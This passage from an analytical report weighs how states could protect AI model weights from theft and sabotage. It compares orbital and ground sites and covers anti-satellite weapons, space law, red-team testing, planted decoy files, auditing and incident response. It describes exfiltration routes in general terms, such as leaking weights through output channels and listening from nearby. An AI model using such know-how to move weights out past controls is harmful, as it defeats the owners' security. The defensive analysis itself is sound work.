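States have shown that they can fly a spacecraft close to a satellite, dock with it and tow it. In 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 moved a dead BeiDou navigation satellite into a disposal orbit above geostationary orbit, according to the U.S. Space Force. In the second half of 2025, SJ-21 repeatedly docked with another Chinese satellite, SJ-25, probably to test refuelling.

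Astronauts have even brought satellites back to Earth. In November 1984 the crew of the Space Shuttle *Discovery* collected two communications satellites that had failed to reach their intended orbits and brought them back in the payload bay, and both were later launched again.

These cases don't show that a spy could seize a working AI satellite, because the BeiDou satellite was dead, SJ-25 was cooperating, and the owners of the two satellites retrieved in 1984 wanted them back. *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) finds no strong public evidence that Chinese missions of this kind are weapons tests. They look more like practice for inspection, repair and refuelling, although some of the same skills would help an attacker.

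A recent failure is equally weak evidence that capturing a satellite is hard. In July 2026 the American company Katalyst launched a spacecraft called Link to grab NASA's Swift telescope and raise its orbit. It would have been the first commercial robot to capture a government satellite that wasn't built for servicing, according to Via Satellite's *Katalyst Link Mission is Unable to Rescue NASA Swift Observatory* (2026). But Link lost two of the three reaction wheels that controlled its orientation and used up much of its fuel while engineers restored control, as The Space Review's *Learning from a satellite servicing mission’s failure* explains. Link still flew within 15 kilometres of Swift, and its robotic arms unfolded. Katalyst had built it in less than a year, and a state with more time and money could do better.

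An AI satellite weighing several tonnes would be hard to steal. The Shuttle, which could bring large satellites back to Earth, retired in 2011, and the American and Chinese robotic spaceplanes are much smaller. A thief would have to cut the computer out or examine it in orbit with robotic arms, while keeping the chips powered so that they didn't lose the weights. The thief could hardly keep this secret, because the owner would notice when the satellite changed course or stopped responding. The thief might get the weights if the enclosure failed, but would otherwise get only blank chips.

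Eavesdropping from nearby is a more realistic threat. In early 2025 Russia launched three satellites that practised approaching to within a kilometre. In May 2026 it moved four military satellites close to a Western radar satellite that Ukraine uses. *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) describes a later encounter. US inspection satellites have also come within about 10 kilometres of other satellites, and Samson and Brett list three Chinese satellites that the US ones approached.

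A spacecraft 1 kilometre from a satellite would receive stray radio signals from the satellite's computer at the same strength as a listener at the fence of a remote base would receive them from a computer inside. Guards at the base can arrest the listener, but a satellite has no guards, so its computer would need heavy shielding, all of which would have to be launched by rocket.

### Weapons that destroy satellites

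A state that can't steal a rival's AI may destroy it instead. China shot down one of its own old weather satellites with a missile in 2007, and Russia destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite in November 2021, creating 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. A missile can reach low orbit in minutes. The strike would destroy the weights along with the satellite, so the attacker would learn nothing about them.

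Higher orbits are safer but not out of range. In 2013 China launched an object that rose to 30,000 kilometres, and American intelligence thinks China probably intends to field weapons that can reach geostationary orbit. China also has ground-based lasers that can damage satellite sensors. According to the U.S. Space Force, Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon, which could threaten every country's satellites at once.

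Attackers have reason to avoid destroying a satellite, because the debris would threaten their own satellites too. Weapons tests have created 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The Secure World Foundation finds that states have used only non-destructive methods, such as jamming and hacking, in active conflicts. But a state might accept the debris if it believed a rival's AI was about to give that rival a decisive military lead.

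NSDPI points out that several satellites are harder to destroy than one, and suggests dividing sensitive data among them so that nobody can get all of it from a single satellite. This would suit an archive better than a running model, because satellites that each held part of the weights would have to exchange data for every token, and losing one could stop the model. If every satellite held a complete copy instead, the system could survive losses, but an attacker would have more copies to target.

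Sites on Earth are vulnerable too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that drones attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. But a satellite is harder to protect than a building, which a state can put under rock and surround with air defences. A satellite has hundreds of square metres of fragile panels and follows a path that anyone with a good radar can predict.

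The risk of destruction also makes theft harder to prevent, because an owner who could quickly lose every satellite has to keep a copy of the weights on Earth, where a spy can try to steal it.

### What the law protects

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the major space powers, including the United States, China and Russia. Under Article VIII, a state keeps ownership of the objects it launches and jurisdiction over those on its register. Towing away another country's satellite without permission would therefore be unlawful, even if the satellite no longer worked.

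A state can't claim the space around its satellite or keep others out of it, as it can close the land and airspace around a base on Earth and arrest anyone who enters. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out national claims to any part of outer space, and no rule sets a minimum distance between satellites. Article IX requires states to respect each other's interests and to consult before doing anything they expect to cause harmful interference, but a satellite listening from 5 kilometres away probably doesn't violate it.

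A secret project would have even less legal protection on the Moon. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens all stations, equipment and vehicles there to representatives of other member states "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable notice so that both sides can discuss safety and avoid disrupting the work. Lawyers disagree about what reciprocity requires, but one common reading is that a state may turn away visitors from a country that doesn't admit its representatives. Nobody has tested the article, because no country has a permanent lunar station yet.

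The right to visit a station probably doesn't include opening its computers or reading its files. But a visit could bring foreign engineers within metres of the machine, where they could study its antennas and power supply or hide a sensor. The owner would have time to switch the computer off first. The treaty also forbids military bases and installations on the Moon, so an AI that planned military operations might be illegal there. The right to visit under Article XII doesn't apply to satellites in orbit, where the treaty bans weapons of mass destruction but not military computers.

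These rules would do little to protect the AI in wartime. The Lowy Institute warns that the wartime status of orbital data centres is unsettled and wants governments to clarify it before anyone launches them. A satellite that helps an army choose targets would probably be a lawful target itself. Russia has said that commercial satellites used for military purposes may become legitimate targets for retaliation.

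### Orbit compared with a guarded site on Earth

The table compares a well-guarded, air-gapped site with a satellite that runs a finished model. In both cases, the state trained the model on Earth.

| Route | Guarded site on Earth | Satellite in low orbit | Effect of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the running machine | A bribed technician or burglar might manage it | A thief needs a spacecraft that can capture and open the satellite | Nearly closed |
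| Staff on the ground | Researchers, technicians and key holders | Researchers, key holders and satellite controllers | Narrowed slightly |
| Parts | Staff can inspect them at any time | Staff can inspect them only before launch | Unchanged before launch, worse afterwards |
| Training site and backups | A spy can copy the weights there | A spy can copy the weights there | Unchanged |
| Ground stations | Not needed if users work on site | An intruder could send commands from one | New route |
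| Command link | Cables inside guarded walls | Radio or laser through open space | New route |
| Software updates | Staff carry them in and can undo them by hand | Operators send them by radio or laser | Worse |
| Smuggling weights out in the output | Guards can cut the cable | Nobody can unplug the transmitter | Worse without a hardware limit |
| Learning from answers | Depends on who sees them | Depends on who sees them | Unchanged |
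| Listening from nearby | Guards can keep people away | A foreign satellite can stay close | Worse |

For most states, a site on Earth is the better choice. Putting the system on a satellite nearly eliminates one important route of attack, physical access to the running machine. But it also gives attackers a command link and ground stations to target, and it leaves the training site as exposed as before. A state worried about its own technicians can get much of the same benefit by sealing the running machine in a tamper-responding enclosure underground and replacing whole units when they fail.

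Putting the model in space might add protection only if it is finished and rarely updated, it has few users and a slow transmitter, and its owner erases every unencrypted copy on Earth after training. The running copy in orbit would then be the only unencrypted one, and nobody on the ground could physically reach it.

Putting the AI in orbit would be most useful to a state that might lose control of its own territory. Invading soldiers could overrun a bunker and perhaps seize the computer before anyone wiped it, but they couldn't seize one in orbit. The government could keep using its AI from a ground station in an allied country, as long as the invader didn't shoot the satellites down.

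## Testing the defences and preparing for a theft

Even after choosing a site, limiting its outgoing bandwidth and vetting its staff, the owner doesn't know whether these defences would stop a capable thief. The owner can test them by hiring people to attack the site before a rival does, and should decide in advance what to do if a rival succeeds.

### Hired attackers

A red team is a group that tries to hack into an organisation, and sometimes to break into its buildings, with the owner's permission. Gekker and colleagues report that companies can buy tests that imitate criminal syndicates and some intelligence agencies, but that no commercial team can fully simulate an OC5 attacker.

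Testers can partly make up for this by starting with some of what a state would obtain. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving them an employee's login, physical access to the site, full technical documents and the network access that a zero-day would provide. At a site built to the rules of Thiergart and colleagues, a team could start with control of one server inside a weight enclave and try to get data past the limit on outgoing traffic, move it across the air gap or carry it out of the building. The team should try to steal a file of random numbers as large as the weights, so that a successful test doesn't endanger the real weights.

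A weak test can do harm by falsely reassuring the owner. Gekker and colleagues warn that organisations often give testers too little money, forbid the most effective tactics or don't have to fix what the testers find. They want written rules on budgets and methods, including malware, deceiving staff and physical entry. They also want some tests run without warning the security team, to see whether it notices. In their example schedule, the owner has two weeks to fix an urgent flaw and four weeks to fix a high-priority one, and then the testers try again. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests.

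Even a demanding test proves less than it seems to. If each attempt on a site has a 26 percent chance of success, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%

Ten failures in a row are fairly good evidence that the testers' chance of success per attempt is below about a quarter, but they are too few to show that it is as low as 1 percent.

A government can also use its own hackers and spies as testers. Gekker and colleagues think these testers can do better than a commercial team because they know how real adversaries work. The testers' report will describe how to rob the site, so the owner has to guard the report as closely as the encryption keys.

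### Planted files and a list of every copy

A planted file is a fake that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any access to it sets off an alarm. It might look like a saved copy of the weights, a page of training notes or a list of passwords. A fake password can also set off an alarm when someone tries to use it.

This method has been used since at least the 1980s. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, noticed an intruder searching for military files. He planted fake documents about a missile defence project, and the intruder spent long enough copying them for telephone engineers to trace the call to Markus Hess in West Germany, who was selling material to the KGB.

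If 5 of 50 files are fakes and an intruder opens 10 at random, the intruder avoids an alarm only if all five fakes are among the 40 unopened files. The chance of an alarm is:

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69%

An insider who knows which files are fake will avoid them, so only two or three people should know. The fakes also don't help against a thief who reads the weights from a running chip's memory.

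The owner also needs a list of every real copy, with its location, its key and the person responsible for it. A three-month training run that saves a checkpoint every three hours produces about 720 copies. If a search of the storage system finds a copy that isn't on the list, someone has been careless or is preparing a theft.

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner also has to count how often machines read each file. If the servers loaded the 2-terabyte model ten times in a month but the storage system sent out 22 terabytes of it, investigators should look for an eleventh copy. If a stolen model turns up with a watermark, they can also use the list of copies to find out who was responsible for that one.

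### Auditors and the White House accord

One reason to bring in outside auditors is that an owner may be tempted to ignore bad results. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

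The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the White House published the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Due by the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
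| January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the safeguards, and try to convene the independent board committee to check progress |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The controls Mascellino describes mainly address what a model might do, such as hacking other systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. An auditor might therefore approve a company's controls without testing whether a spy could copy the model's weights.

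The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator whose client can end the contract has a reason to be lenient. Gekker and colleagues suggest borrowing from financial auditing, where American law limits the consulting services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

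Auditors also need up-to-date tests. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Who could audit a secret project

A secret state project has no customers, shareholders or reporters asking to see an audit. Few people have both a top-level clearance and experience with frontier AI, and many of those who do may already work on the project or hope to. The project's managers can also classify an embarrassing finding so that hardly anyone reads it.

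The government could divide the work of checking the defences among three groups. Hackers from an agency that doesn't run the project could attack the site, while inspectors check the lists of copies and keys. Cleared staff working for the legislature could read the full results and ask why a flaw is still open. The project's director should not control promotions for anyone in these groups.

Some inspectors should work at the site all year. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at every operating reactor, and Gekker and colleagues suggest this arrangement as a model for AI. Resident inspectors can notice a propped-open door or a skipped check that managers would correct before an annual visit. But they may become too friendly with the staff, so the government should replace them every few years.

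Inspectors can begin with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied how states could check each other's AI projects. They expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, while most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of research. A government can also use interviews at home, where it can order its employees to answer.

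### A year without an alarm

If the alarms stay silent for a year, the owner may conclude that nobody has stolen the model. How much the silence means depends on the chance that the alarms would have detected a theft. Suppose the owner thought there was a 30 percent chance of a theft during the year, and the alarms catch one theft in five. After a silent year, the chance that a theft has happened is still:

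(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

If the alarms catch four thefts in five, the chance falls to 8 percent. Surprise tests help the owner estimate which figure is more accurate, though real spies may be harder to catch than testers.

Skilled intruders can stay hidden for years. According to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), Chinese state hackers kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, and spent ten months inside one small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. The study also notes that data centres rarely report physical intrusions because no law generally requires it, so the public record is a poor guide to how often they happen.

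### The first day and the first month

Gekker and colleagues found that existing plans for responding to hackers don't properly cover the theft of a model. An owner should settle at least these decisions beforehand:

| Decision | First day | First month |
|---|---|---|
| What did the thief take? | Save the logs and compare the outgoing data with the answers sent | Retrace the thief's route and check every copy, key and research file along it |
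| Which systems are suspect? | Cut the enclave's outgoing line and disconnect suspect machines | Rebuild or replace them, then have the testers attack again |
| Which keys must change? | Replace the keys to the remaining copies | Replace staff logins and the keys that sign software |
| Who needs a warning? | The head of government and allies who run the model | Other allies and any company with the same flaw |
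| Which plans relied on a lead? | Suspend operations that would fail if an enemy had the model | Review military, diplomatic and research plans |

Staff should disconnect suspect machines from the network but leave them switched on, because turning them off erases the evidence in their memory. They should create replacement keys on a machine the intruder never reached, or the intruder may steal those too.

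Investigators may want to watch an intruder for a few days to identify it, which can be worth the risk on the outer network. Inside a weight enclave, the owner should cut the line at once, because part of a model is worth much less than all of it. The cap on the line's transfer rate also limits how much the thief can have taken by that route. If a compressed copy takes at least 12 days to send and the intruder had control for 3, no more than a quarter of it got out through the line.

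Someone must have the authority to respond to a theft at any hour. Gekker and colleagues recommend that organisations name this person in advance and rehearse thefts with everyone involved. A rehearsal might reveal that only one employee knows how to replace the keys, so nobody could do it while that employee was away.

Allies need a warning because the thief can use the copy to practise attacking the original. If an ally uses the same model to screen email for malicious files, the thief can try thousands of disguises on the stolen copy until one gets through, then send that one to the ally. The owner should therefore stop relying on the stolen model for any defensive task, even if the original still works.

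The owner also has to decide whether to punish the thief. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring AI theft and sabotage as their top priority. It would include a detailed secret plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning. Officials can often identify the state behind an attack, but find it harder to prove this in public. Sanctions won't undo a theft, though they might discourage another.

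### What a stolen model is worth

A government cannot undo the theft of a model. The thief can keep encrypted copies on drives in several cities, so bombing the data centre that runs the model wouldn't destroy every copy. If the thief agreed to delete the model, inspectors could watch the thief erase drives but couldn't prove that no other copies existed.

The copy does lose value as newer models appear. Take a thief with a tenth of the owner's computers and a stolen model six months older than the owner's best. Assume that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given task every eight months, roughly the rate that Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated for training language models between 2012 and 2023. Six months of progress then lets the owner do 2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7 times as much with the same chips, for a total advantage of about 17 to 1. If the thief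 steals nothing more and can't improve the copy, the gap widens:

| Age of the stolen model | Advantage from better methods | Total advantage with ten times the computers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 17 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 28 times |
| 18 months | 4.8 times | 48 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 80 times |

This is reassuring if the two states are competing at work on a huge scale, such as developing new drugs or training the next model, but less so if the thief needs only one success. If the owner can run 10,000 copies, the thief can run 1,000. Working continuously for 30 days, those 1,000 copies would put in 720,000 hours, the same as 4,500 people working 160 hours each. That could be enough to find a flaw in the control software of a power grid. The owner's best response is to have its own, newer copies look for such flaws first and to get them fixed, ideally before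 any theft.

The gain also depends on what the thief already has. If a state's best model is 18 months behind the owner's, stealing a copy that is six months old gains it a year. A state only four months behind gains little from the same weights, though it might learn something from studying them.

### The cost in research speed

Strong protection slows researchers down, but there are no good measurements of how much. Estimates of the hardware slowdown from confidential computing are 10 to 20 percent, and Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10 percent for a sealed module holding the weights. Closed compartments and delayed repairs may slow research far more, because they affect people as well as machines.

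In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a single company that slows down by 10 percent might lose customers to less careful competitors. But he thinks a country does better by keeping 90 percent of its progress to itself than by working at full speed and having a rival steal everything.

The argument holds even for a much larger slowdown if the project starts with a long lead. Suppose it starts 12 months ahead of a rival that progresses as fast as the project would without security measures. If those measures slow the project by 10 percent for two years, it loses 2.4 months and is still 9.6 months ahead. Without protection, a rival that stole the newest model every six months would never be more than six months behind, and would be three months behind on average. Security would have to slow the project by more than 37 percent over the two years to reduce its lead to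 less than three months.

A state with only a short lead should protect the weights and keys strictly but spare most researchers the heaviest restrictions. A project that starts 3 months ahead but works 30 percent slower under those restrictions for two years ends up about 4 months behind. A rival that is nearly level also has less to gain from theft.

### Whether secrecy invites sabotage

A rival that can't steal a model may try to stop its owner from finishing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any great power would try to stop another from gaining a decisive lead in AI. The lagging state would fear domination if the project succeeded and disaster if its builders lost control of the system. It could hack the training run or, in the extreme, attack power stations and data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual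 Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that it could discourage states from racing for dominance.

Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out that a state can't easily tell how close a rival is to building such a system, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack would destroy a country, whereas a sabotaged project might be running again within months, and its owner would have a motive to retaliate.

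Sabotage is still a serious danger. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 were the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI, according to the American Security Project. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the data centres supported American military and intelligence work.

But weak security would be a poor way to prevent sabotage. An intruder who can copy the weights can often damage them too, and an air gap hinders both theft and sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want states to protect weights, particularly from terrorists. A state can keep the weights secret while telling rivals roughly how large the project is and what it is for. It could even let foreign inspectors count the chips, which Scher and Thiergart think states could arrange immediately. The inspectors might be spies, so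 they should see the chips before the weights arrive, or with the machines switched off.

A state can also prepare for an attack by building a second site. In *Securing the Stack*, full protection against failure means duplicating everything, including the power supply, the cooling and the AI hardware. The second site could take over within hours if it had a current copy of the weights, but that copy would need the same guards, vetted staff and cap on outgoing data as the first.
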